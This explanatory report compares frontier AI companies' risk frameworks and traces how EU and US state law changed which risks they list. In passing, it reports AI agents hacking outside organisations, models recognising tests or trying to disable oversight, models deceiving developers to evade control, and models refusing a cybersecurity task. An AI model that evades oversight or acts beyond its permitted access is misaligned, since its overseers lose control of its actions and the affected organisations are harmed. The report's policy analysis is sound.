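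### NVIDIA's four hazards

NVIDIA also starts from context, but it makes an exception for frontier models. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company applies its general method for assessing AI products to these models. For ordinary products, NVIDIA keeps a collection of possible hazards, drawn partly from databases of past AI incidents. For frontier models, it says it must also consider "speculative risks", because these models can do many things that nobody specified in advance. This reasoning is close to the objection to Cohere's approach.

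NVIDIA lists four hazards that frontier models may present:

- **Cyber offence**, such as finding or exploiting flaws in computer systems.
- **CBRN risks**, where AI helps people develop or use weapons of mass destruction.
- **Persuasion and manipulation**, including disinformation, influence operations and the erosion of democratic values.
- **At-scale discrimination**, meaning bias and unlawful discrimination that AI systems make possible.

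Of the twelve companies in METR's comparison, only NVIDIA puts discrimination on the same list as weapons of mass destruction. Cohere includes it as an everyday harm, and most of the others leave it to separate programmes. NVIDIA derives its hazards from its principles for trustworthy AI, which it bases on human rights and law, so it makes sense that the list includes discrimination. NVIDIA says it then checked the list against existing literature.

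Neither loss of control nor automated AI research is on the list. NVIDIA does treat autonomy as a factor that increases risk, and suggests limiting a model's ability to set its own goals or carry out long tasks. But it doesn't describe a scenario in which a model resists its developers.

NVIDIA's proposed tests are a poor match for the hazards. For manipulation, it suggests TruthfulQA, FEVER and GLUE, which it says measure a model's tendency to produce false or misleading content. A model could do well on all three and still be very persuasive, since persuasive messages are often true. To detect unintended abilities, it suggests adapting ARC, a set of school science questions. NVIDIA admits that few public benchmarks target frontier risks directly, and uses red-teaming to cover some of the gaps.

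### How NVIDIA scores a model

Each model gets a score from 1 to 5 on three criteria, and the highest of the three becomes its overall score. The table gives some of NVIDIA's examples:

| Score | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retail, entertainment or no intended industry | Object detection, translation | Answers requests through an interface |
| 2 | Finance, education, manufacturing | Text generation, speech synthesis | Agent that behaves predictably |
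| 3 | Healthcare, transport, politics | Molecule discovery | Agent that behaves less predictably |
| 4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, or many distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight |
| 5 | – | Many undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent that needs no approval |

If a shop uses a model that recognises objects in camera images to count stock, and the model only answers requests, it scores 1 on each criterion and 1 overall. If a hospital uses the same model to keep track of surgical instruments, its intended use scores 3, so the model scores 3 overall. Cases like this are the most convincing argument for considering context, because the model hasn't changed but a mistake could now injure a patient.

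A frontier chatbot built for no particular industry scores 1 for use, 5 for capabilities and 1 for autonomy. Its overall score is 5, which is sensible, but only because NVIDIA takes the highest of the three. A model with no intended industry gets the lowest possible rating for use, although it is the hardest kind to keep in any one setting.

The score determines who must approve the model. At 1 or 2, engineers document the test results. At 3, they also document their safeguards, and someone reviews these periodically. A model that scores 4 needs a detailed risk assessment and the approval of a business unit's leader, while a 5 needs the approval of an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee. Ordinary safeguards don't reduce the score, but NVIDIA can lower a 5 to a 4 by testing the model under well-defined conditions and then technically restricting it to those conditions.

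That restriction addresses the problem of models being used outside their setting better than anything Cohere offers. But it is hard to apply to a model people can download, and NVIDIA describes itself as a provider of open-source models. Simkin and colleagues accept that there are fewer ways to reduce the risks of a downloadable model.

### How NVIDIA scores a hazard

The detailed assessment gives each hazard a second score, from 1 to 64:

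Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 (very low probability) to 4 (high probability). Each of the other four factors runs from 0.5 to 2, and a higher number is always worse. For example, a permanent harm scores 2 for duration, and an easily detected hazard scores 0.5 for detectability.

NVIDIA's example is a model that someone prompts to spread disinformation. It gives the hazard a score of 49 before safeguards and 5 after them, without showing the individual values. No combination of the permitted values produces 49, and the nearest possible score is 48. The values below are one way to get from 48 to 5 with the three safeguards NVIDIA names:

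| Factor | Before | After | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | High probability (4) | Very low probability (1) | Block toxic prompts |
| Duration | Intermittent (1) | Intermittent (1) | – |
| Speed of onset | Instantaneous (2) | Rapid (1) | Limit the rate of requests |
| Detectability | Hidden (2) | Easy to detect (0.5) | Add an invisible watermark |
| Predictability | Random (2) | Random (2) | – |
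| **Score** | **4 × 3 × 4 = 48** | **1 × 2 × 2.5 = 5** | |

The three safeguards can reduce the 48 to a 5 only if the filter lowers the frequency from the highest value to the lowest. A filter for toxic prompts seems unlikely to do that, because a request for a false news story can be polite, and many would look like ordinary writing tasks.

A more serious problem is that the formula's measure of severity leaves out the number of people harmed. It depends only on how long the harm lasts and how quickly it begins. An engineered pandemic with a very low probability could score at most 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, however many people it killed. Discrimination that was very likely, permanent, gradual, hard to detect and uniform would score 4 × 2.5 × 2 = 20. NVIDIA says the exact scores matter less than how risks compare with one another, but the formula gets the comparison wrong in this case.

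NVIDIA's framework ranks a common injustice above a very unlikely disaster because it leaves out scale. There may be a good argument for that ranking, but NVIDIA does not make one. NVIDIA also gives no score at which it would refuse to release a model. METR credits NVIDIA with conditions for halting development, because it promises mechanisms to pause "when necessary", but not with conditions for halting deployment.

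### Whether NVIDIA now develops frontier models

In the version that applies from August 2025, Simkin and colleagues write that frontier models "are not currently under development at NVIDIA". Like xAI's first draft, the framework was therefore a plan for models the company did not yet have.

This may no longer be true. In March 2026 NVIDIA and Mistral announced a partnership to develop frontier open models, according to Claw Times, a minor news site. If the report is accurate, NVIDIA is at least helping to build models that it calls frontier in its publicity.

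They might still fall outside the framework's definition, which, like Meta's in 2025, covers only models more advanced than any existing one. But in the scoring table, a model with "undefined capabilities" scores 5 whether or not it is more advanced than existing models. NVIDIA would do better to use the table's test throughout.

### The signatories without a framework

Cohere and NVIDIA published their reasoning, but eight of the twenty signatories had not published a framework for severe risks by December 2025, according to METR's index of the published documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. That number does not appear to have changed since.

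| Signatory | Position in December 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Summary of its existing AI governance | No sign of a framework for severe risks |
| Samsung Electronics | Safety framework for on-device AI | No sign of a wider framework |
| Mistral AI | None | None by June 2026, and no sign of one since |
| Zhipu AI, now Z.ai | None | None by June 2026, and no sign of one since |
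| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute | None | No sign of one |

IBM and Samsung are borderline cases. IBM described how it already governed AI, which is useful to customers but is not what it promised in Seoul. Samsung's document covers AI that runs on devices such as phones, so it also limits its assessment to a particular setting.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most recent evidence on Mistral and Z.ai. It graded nine developers on information available by 3 June. The institute campaigns against risks from advanced AI, but an outside panel of seven experts assigned the grades. Z.ai received a D- overall and Mistral an F, the lowest score of the nine. Mistral did not answer the institute's questionnaire, which may have lowered its grade but does not affect whether it has published a framework.

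Z.ai has joined DeepSeek and Alibaba in a Chinese industry commitment on AI safety, which asks companies to prepare for security incidents and to tell the public about their models' capabilities and limits. The Future of Life Institute lists the commitment only for reference, since none of the three has published a framework of its own. Z.ai has a safety centre with more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. In October 2025 its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, so it is odd that Z.ai has not published the much more modest policy it promised in 2024.

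Mistral's absence is easier to explain. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics", and has said that there is little scientific evidence for claims of existential risk, including the claim that language models could generate biological weapons. Cohere makes a similar argument about evidence. In September 2026 Mensch accused leading AI companies of using the safety debate to cover up their own "negligence", according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Mistral CEO Says US AI Safety Debate Masks Competitors' 'Negligence'* (2026).

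But Mensch does think AI poses a large risk, and he sees its influence on how people think and vote as the biggest danger in the near future. Several larger signatories set no threshold for that risk, so a framework from Mistral that put manipulation first would have been valuable. As a signatory of the EU Code of Practice, Mistral may have given European regulators a framework that it has not published.

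The gap matters more since Mistral released its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026. Mistral describes it as one of the world's strongest models for cybersecurity. It solved 93% of the hacking challenges in Cybench, far more than Amazon's Nova models. It also scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test that involves reproducing a real software flaw and then fixing it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero on that test because they refused the task.

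Mistral argues that these refusals leave defenders worse off. Defenders often have to prove a flaw is real before they can fix it, and a company under attack needs an AI provider that won't block the work. Mistral therefore wants organisations to run the model "under their own policies". Mistral takes the argument for context further than Cohere does, because it would let the user decide what is acceptable.

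It is a good argument for giving defenders access, and Mistral initially did something close to that. Before releasing the weights, it gave cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities a less restricted version to test. Later in October, it released the weights to everyone, including attackers. The testing may have given Mistral good reason to think this was safe, but without a published framework, outsiders don't know what result would have persuaded it to keep the weights private.

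## How EU and US state law changed the lists

The first frameworks came from voluntary promises, but by 2026 the largest developers also had to comply with laws. The Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act specifies four risks, and California and New York have each defined catastrophic risk by statute. The three texts overlap heavily, but only the EU's covers harmful manipulation. If a company added manipulation to its framework, California's law was therefore probably not the reason, which makes it possible to separate the EU's influence from California's.

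### The four risks in the EU Code

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". It defines these broadly, as risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. They may affect public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under that definition alone, a company would be almost as free to choose its list as it was after Seoul.

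The Code narrows the choice. Independent experts prepared it, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. Everyone else has to show it some other way. The risks are in the Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full:

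- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.** A model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to obtain or much more destructive.
- **Loss of control.** People lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include deception, power-seeking, self-replication, and models that create or improve other models.
- **Cyber offence.** A model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
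- **Harmful manipulation.** A model enables the "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do, aimed either at the public at large or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

The Code treats automated AI research as one possible source of risk, not as a separate item, and mentions it under loss of control. Meta also put it there in 2026. Amazon and Microsoft had already listed it before the Code came out.

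The Code lists the factors behind its choice of four risks. A risk counts more heavily if it grows with a model's abilities or reach, materialises quickly, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people do disproportionate harm. Meta's four tests also include speed and irreversibility, but Meta requires an outcome to have at least one of the two. The Code treats them only as contributing factors, so a gradual and reversible harm can still qualify. Like most of the companies, the Code does not show how each risk it chose measures up against its factors.

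The Code's signatories must always assess the four risks, and they must also look for others. To find other risks, a company lists candidates, analyses each one and keeps those that are systemic. The Code's examples of candidates include major accidents, discrimination, damage to public mental health and concentration of power.

For each of the four specified risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. For any other risk, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. One of the main reasons companies gave for leaving risks out was that they were hard to measure. Meta gave this reason for leaving out physical autonomy, and G42 gave it for shortening its list. A signatory cannot use it to avoid setting tiers for manipulation, which is one of the four specified risks.

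### Who signed

The European Commission lists eight of the twenty Seoul signatories as having signed the whole Code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. The safety chapter contains the list of risks, so for this comparison xAI's signature is equivalent to a full one. The Commission does not list the other eleven, which include Meta, NVIDIA, Naver and G42.

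Signing the Code commits some companies to more work than others. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such a model, though they warned that the number of models above the threshold could soon reach the hundreds. Cohere's framework sets no threshold for any of the four risks. That would be hard to reconcile with the Code if the chapter covers one of Cohere's models, but if it covers none, signing requires very little of Cohere on these risks.

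Meta refused to sign the EU code of practice. Euronews (2025) reported Meta's complaint that the code would hold back innovation and that Europe was on "the wrong path on AI". The complaint was about European regulation in general and did not single out any of the four risks. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta gave up these advantages by refusing, and it still has to comply with the Act.

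### California and New York

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect the following January. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk by both the size of the harm and what the model does to cause it. New York's RAISE Act originally had its own definition, but an amendment replaced it with California's, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists the same three kinds of conduct as California's law, in almost the same words.

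| | EU Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Enabling CBRN attacks or accidents | Giving expert-level help to create or release a CBRN weapon |
| Cyberattacks | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Not specified | Conduct without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it |
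| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A model evades the control of its developer or user |
| Manipulation | Strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs | Not covered |
| Minimum harm | No figure | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |

The state definition of a cyberattack covers only attacks that a model carries out without human oversight. It excludes cases where a criminal uses a model to write malware but supervises the attack. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft go further than the state laws require on this point, since they all list attacks in which a model helps a human hacker.

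Both states also exclude information that people can already get, in much the same form, from a source "other than a foundation model". At least for information, this rules out rivals' chatbots as a baseline, as Anthropic did in 2023.

Neither state's law covers manipulation as the EU does. The closest wording is "theft by false pretense", which would apply if a model acting alone swindled people out of more than $1 billion in a single incident. The laws mention deception only where a model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring. A model that helped a government mislead millions of voters would fit none of the three kinds of conduct, and a distorted election is not an injury or a loss of property. In its findings, California's legislature named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the dangers it had in mind.

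The main duties in both states fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must also explain how they manage risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They would find it difficult to meet that last requirement without discussing loss of control.

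### Using manipulation as the test

Manipulation is the most useful risk for judging how the law influenced the lists. Companies listed weapons and cyberattacks long before any of these texts existed, so those two risks are no evidence of the law's influence. Loss of control is only weak evidence, because the EU and both states cover it.

| Company | Signed the Code's safety chapter | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
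|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Added February 2026 | Added February 2026 |
| xAI | Yes | Listed since February 2025 | Added June 2026 |
| Meta | No | Added April 2026 | Not listed |
| Amazon | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

The evidence of European influence is strong for Microsoft and xAI, which both refer to the Code and borrow its language. Microsoft defines loss of control as a state in which a model "can no longer be reliably directed, modified, or shut down", and its definition of manipulation closely paraphrases the Code's. xAI borrowed much more. It uses the Code's five steps for analysing a risk, in the same order, and its suggested sources of information, from web searches to "lay interviews", follow the Code's list almost item by item. The shared wording makes it unlikely that the two companies arrived at the same four risks independently.

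Meta's list is what one would expect if the company had considered California's SB 53 but not the Code. Several other changes in its 2026 framework also match SB 53. Meta now covers models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and it no longer counts general-purpose AI among the existing tools when judging whether an outcome is new. Its main standard is whether a model would be a material factor in the harm, which resembles the law's test of whether a developer's activities would "materially contribute" to it. One of its two loss-of-control outcomes is a model that defeats monitoring, which is close to the law's wording on circumventing oversight. Each of these matches could have other explanations. Microsoft, for example, was already using the 10^26 figure in February 2025, before SB 53 passed. Together, though, they suggest that Meta consulted the text of SB 53 when it revised its framework.

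Amazon signed the whole Code, but its public list apparently still includes neither risk. Perhaps none of its models was powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply. Amazon may also have given European regulators a separate document, since signatories must show the EU's AI Office their unredacted frameworks but may publish less. OpenAI keeps two lists. It removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 but has risk tiers for manipulation in its separate Frontier Governance Framework.

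Two of the three signatories in the table, Microsoft and xAI, listed manipulation, as the European explanation predicts. Meta, the one company that refused to sign, did not. The sample is very small, and the companies chose whether to sign. A company that did not want to assess manipulation had a reason to reject the Code, so Meta may have refused to sign and left manipulation off its list for the same reason. The comparison supports the claim that the Code led Microsoft and xAI to list manipulation, but it can't show that Meta would have listed it if it had signed.

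### Evidence, the AI Act and Google as rival explanations

Companies may have changed their lists because the models changed. Developers were selling more agents in 2025 and 2026, and testers were finding models that recognised tests or tried to disable oversight. This could explain why Microsoft and Meta added loss of control, even if the law had no influence. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, an OpenAI agent hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, days before the EU gained its enforcement powers. This was the most famous incident, but it came too late to affect the new lists from Microsoft, Meta and xAI, which had already been published.

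New evidence explains much less well why companies added manipulation to their lists. Two months before xAI made manipulation a risk domain, its own testing had found no significant risk of advanced persuasion in Grok 4.20. Microsoft published no findings on manipulation. The timing of EU enforcement is a better explanation, at least for xAI, whose new framework took effect about five weeks before the EU could start imposing fines.

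The AI Act also binds Meta, which complicates the comparison. But the Act defines systemic risk in general terms, and the specific duty to assess manipulation comes from the Code, so Meta's omission of manipulation is not evidence against European influence, as it would be if the Act required companies to list it. Meta can argue that its models pose no systemic risk of this kind, or it can assess the risk in documents that only regulators see. The comparison therefore measures the Code's effect on published lists and provides little evidence of what the Act makes companies do in private.

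Google DeepMind introduced a capability level for manipulation in September 2025, before Microsoft or xAI, so those two could have followed Google instead of the EU. Their wording makes this unlikely, and Microsoft's change log mentions the Code and the two state laws but not Google. The Code may also have prompted Google's decision, which came two months after the Code was published, and Google was among the first signatories. But Google may have been planning the change for much longer.

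Companies also influenced lawmakers. The experts who led the work on the safety chapter say developers gave feedback over several rounds of drafting. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, and that the bill aimed to make reporting consistent. For weapons and cyberattacks, then, the law mostly codified what companies were already doing. Anthropic had covered autonomous models in 2023, so loss of control was also on a company's list before the law required it. OpenAI had listed persuasion that year too, but dropped it a few months before the Code made assessing manipulation mandatory for signatories, so manipulation is where the law changed companies' lists most.

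### What changed besides the names

The Code requires companies to do much more than list a specified risk. The table compares some of these requirements with what Microsoft and xAI have published on manipulation.

| Required by the Code | Microsoft, February 2026 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios for how the harm could occur | Promises to model every tracked risk; describes no scenario for manipulation | Says it has developed scenarios; describes none for manipulation |
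| State-of-the-art model evaluations | Still researching how to evaluate models before deployment | A general promise; no test of manipulation named |
| Measurable tiers of capability | None; still researching what risk to accept | Mentions risk tiers but does not define them |

Microsoft and xAI may have told the AI Office more than they told the public. Microsoft seems unlikely to have given the office risk tiers, though, because it says it is still deciding what level of risk to accept. A signatory with a covered model was supposed to have decided that already.

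The duty to look for further risks has also had little visible effect. The drafters meant the four listed risks as a minimum, and the process xAI describes for finding others closely follows the Code's. But neither xAI nor Microsoft has yet published a risk that it found through such a search.

The law had a clearer effect on procedure. Microsoft now bases the scope of its screening largely on the EU and state laws, and its 30-day deadline for publishing material changes matches the one in California and New York. When it fine-tunes another company's model and does not know how much computing went into that model, it sets the trigger for screening at a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The screening rules determine which models get tested, so they could matter more in practice than two new headings without thresholds.

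California also requires a company to publish a justification whenever it materially changes its framework. In Seoul, companies promised to explain their thresholds but not their choice of risks, and this requirement could have filled that gap. But in their change logs, Microsoft gives little reason for its changes beyond the new laws, and Meta only describes what changed. Amazon has not changed its list, so the requirement does not make it justify that list.

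SB 53 may have done some harm by making published frameworks less precise. It requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes and forbids materially false statements about its compliance. The rule is sensible, but it makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. In August 2025 xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own limit for dishonesty, and in June 2026 it removed the limit. Microsoft deleted its definition of the capabilities that trigger deeper testing a month after SB 53 took effect. The law is at most part of the explanation, since xAI kept its limit in the December 2025 version, which already used California's definition of catastrophic risk. But a company subject to both EU and California rules now has some reason to put its measurable tiers in the copy for European regulators and keep the public version general.

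### Enforcement in late 2026

The EU gained its main enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Stan reported in July that the evaluation unit had only 36 staff. The experts behind the safety chapter had recommended in 2025 that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100.

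The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, explains that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their specific duties under the Act. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, did not name the recipients. She told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

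In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers incidents during testing. The Code applies to testing more clearly, because signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code, so they may have agreed to do more than the Act can require.

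By late November the Commission was still gathering information. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Several European organisations and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves.

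The reported questions concern security, outside testing, monitoring and runaway agents. None is about manipulation or why a company left a risk off its list. If this pattern continues, signatories will have a strong reason to improve their work on loss of control and cyberattacks, but a much weaker one to find the missing thresholds for manipulation.

New York's RAISE Act is unlikely to change the lists. It now uses California's definition, so a developer that already complies with SB 53 will not have to add any risk. The governor signed the amended act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Microsoft cited the act in its February change log, before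 the final text was law.

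## Do business models explain the differences?

The EU Code and SB 53 explain several of the 2026 changes, but most companies published their first lists before either text was final. Another possible explanation is that each company chose risks to suit its business. If so, a company would leave out risks that its own products create or that would restrict how it sells, and include risks that its customers ask about.

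A company's business model can explain almost any list of risks after the fact. For example, one could say that a company selling coding tools lists cyberattacks because its customers asked about them, or omits them because its own product creates the risk. A fair test therefore requires predicting a company's list before reading it. It also has to give little weight to biological weapons and cyberattacks, which nearly every company lists whatever it sells.

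### Stated reasons and suspected motives

No company has said that it left out a risk for commercial reasons. Cohere comes closest to supporting the hypothesis, since it openly puts its business customers' concerns first, but that only explains which risks it included. When Meta announced its short list in February 2025, it called open sourcing "not optional" and essential to American leadership in technology, but it did not say that a longer list would have made open releases harder.

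Outsiders have suggested less flattering motives. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that more companies would publish frameworks that week to appear to meet the Seoul commitments. *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, links Meta's case for open models to its search for a new commercial foothold, a personal AI agent that would tie together its social networks, messaging apps and smart glasses.

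Both suggestions are plausible, but neither is evidence about why Meta left out a particular risk. The first is about why companies published frameworks at all, and the second is about why Meta favours open models.

### A prediction for each kind of business

| Business | Prediction | What happened | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights (Meta) | A short list, without the risks that open release makes worse | A short list in 2025, but with weapons and cyberattacks on it | Mixed |
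| Social networks (Meta, xAI) | No manipulation | Both left it out in 2025; xAI added it in 2026 | Mixed |
| Hosting other companies' models (Amazon, Microsoft) | Similar lists that do not restrict hosted models | Amazon exempts hosted models; the lists diverged in 2026 | Mixed |
| Business software (Cohere) | Everyday business harms first | Bias and insecure code are the likeliest harms in its examples | Good |
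| Chips (NVIDIA) | No risk that would justify limits on computing power | No loss of control or automated AI research | Good, but not distinctive |
| Coding tools (Magic) | No automated AI research | Magic listed it | Poor |
| State-linked or national providers (G42, Naver) | Risks that worry the home country, and none that would restrict government customers | G42 dropped autonomous decisions; Naver changed its whole list | Mixed |

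Business models most clearly fail to explain Magic's choices, because it listed automated AI research as a risk even though it was apparently trying to build that ability. The first threat it listed, cyberattacks, also depends on the skill it was training its models to have.

Business models best explain Cohere's choice of risks, but Amazon and Microsoft also sell to businesses. Their customers presumably worry about biased summaries and insecure code too, yet both companies deal with everyday harms in programmes separate from their frameworks. Customers' worries may therefore determine what safety work a company does but not what it puts in its framework.

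Hosting other developers' models does more to explain which models a company's framework covers than which risks it assesses. A cloud company can earn money from models that other developers built, and a framework that covered those models could force it to withdraw one. Amazon's framework covers only Amazon's own models. Microsoft's screening rules apply to another developer's model if Microsoft fine-tunes it heavily, but apparently not if Microsoft only hosts it. Hosting can't explain why the two companies' lists of risks diverged in 2026, because their cloud businesses are very similar.

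NVIDIA earns more when developers train larger models, so it has a reason not to list risks that people cite when they call for limits on computing power. The main ones are loss of control and automated AI research, and NVIDIA lists neither. But Cohere and G42, which don't sell chips, also left out both.

G42 might want to avoid limits on what governments do with AI, and it did drop the risk of autonomous decisions, for which it had named defence as an example. But it had raised that risk itself and kept it as a possible addition, which would be odd if it were trying to hide it. Naver's growing use of AI in its own services explains its new emphasis on users. Its position as a national provider can't explain why its list of risks changed, because it was a national provider both in 2024, when its framework began with the disempowerment of humanity, and in 2026, when it removed that risk.

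### Social networks and manipulation

Manipulation is the best test because the commercial motive for not assessing it is easy to see. Meta's main business is advertising, which is a form of persuasion. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) calls it a "$100B annual cashflow ad machine". A threshold for persuasion would require Meta to measure how well its models change people's minds, and a high score could be awkward for a company that sells advertisers access to those people. xAI had a similar conflict of interest once it combined with the social network X in March 2025.

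If this motive explains the omission, companies without a large social network should have been more likely to list manipulation. The table covers the twelve companies that had frameworks in December 2025. It classifies OpenAI by its Preparedness Framework and treats YouTube as a social network.

| | Listed manipulation | Did not list it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a major social network | Google | Meta, xAI |
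| Does not, or only as a smaller part of its business | NVIDIA | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |

One of the three companies with a major social network listed manipulation, compared with one of the other nine. This is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, but the numbers are far too small for the difference to mean much. The classification is also debatable, because Microsoft owns LinkedIn, Amazon owns the streaming site Twitch, and Naver runs blogs and forums. Counting those three as companies with a major social network makes the rate one in six in both groups.

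Meta's social networks add little to the explanation of why it left out manipulation. Most companies without a major network left it out too, and their reasons would also apply to Meta. Manipulation is hard to measure and depends heavily on context, as Microsoft argued. Amazon's and Microsoft's omissions do not strictly refute the hypothesis, since a social network could be one reason to leave out manipulation while other companies had different reasons.

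Google is only a partial counterexample. Its threshold, which Winsome Marketing quotes, concerns a model that changes people's beliefs and behaviour "over the course of interactions with the model". This describes a chatbot persuading its user, so Google could adopt it without measuring what YouTube recommends. But Meta could have adopted the same narrow definition, and xAI did list manipulation in June 2026, when it and X belonged to the same group.

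### Why Meta lists scams

The hypothesis also has to explain why Meta treats large-scale fraud as a catastrophic outcome. Criminals look for victims on social networks and messaging apps, so Meta's own products help to spread this harm. A company that wanted to keep its products' problems off the list would surely have left out fraud first. Meta even names methods such as "pig butchering", the slow grooming of a victim for their savings.

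The hypothesis could still hold if Meta lists harms that outsiders cause by abusing its services and omits harms to which it might contribute. Scammers are outsiders, while the people behind a manipulative campaign may be ordinary advertisers, and Meta's own ranking systems may help them. But scammers can buy advertisements too, which weakens the distinction. The distinction also comes from Meta's list, so the same list can't be used to test it.

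### Open weights and the length of the list

Once Meta publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them, cut off an abusive user, or add a filter when somebody discovers a new danger. On safety grounds, a company that releases open weights should assess more risks than its rivals, because any risk it overlooks before release will remain.

Meta's commercial interests favor a shorter list of risk domains. Meta must bring any high risk rating down to moderate before release, which is harder for an open model because users can train away its refusals. Each added domain therefore increases the chance that Meta will have to withhold the weights.

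Meta's 2025 list was short, as the commercial argument predicts, but it kept weapons and cyberattacks, the domains in which open weights help an attacker most. In its 2026 framework, Meta argues that loss of control may be about equally likely however it deploys a model. A company trying to protect its open releases would therefore have gained more by dropping biological weapons than by dropping loss of control. Perhaps Meta could not drop biological weapons, because every earlier list included them and the omission would have looked terrible. In that case, the commercial motive could have affected only the risks Meta was free to leave out.

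Meta also had an easier way to protect open releases than keeping its list of risks short. The 2025 standard, "uniquely enable", let it take existing models into account, so a lenient threshold could provide much of the same protection. Releasing open weights also does not require a short list, since NVIDIA publishes open models and lists four hazards, including manipulation.

Meta argues that openness improves safety. In 2025 it wrote that it learns from the wider community's independent assessments of its models. It does learn from them, but the lessons are more useful for improving the next model than for fixing one that people have already downloaded.

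### Whether the closed models came first

| Date | Meta's approach to weights | Meta's list |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Calls open sourcing "not optional" | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons |
| July 2025 | Zuckerberg signals more caution | No change |
| 7–8 April 2026 | Launches Muse Spark without open weights | Adds loss of control |
| August 2026 | Releases a small open model | No announced change |
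| October 2026 | Keeps Muse Wonder closed; releases Muse Spark Open | Same three domains for Muse Wonder |

Meta signalled the move towards closed models about eight months before it lengthened its list of risks. The Decoder reported that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg took a more cautious line on open source in a July 2025 letter on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Tom's Guide's *Zuckerberg reveals Meta’s AI superintelligence breakthrough* was blunter, reporting that Meta would stop releasing its most advanced models to the public. Meta released the first closed model a day after the new framework, according to its *Introducing Muse Spark*.

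This order fits the hypothesis, because Meta could accept a longer list of risks once it no longer planned to publish its best weights. But California passed SB 53 during the same eight months, and Meta's 2026 framework matches that law in several details. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) links the fuller frameworks from Meta, xAI and others to approaching deadlines in the US and EU. The timing doesn't show whether Meta lengthened its list because of its release plans or because of regulation.

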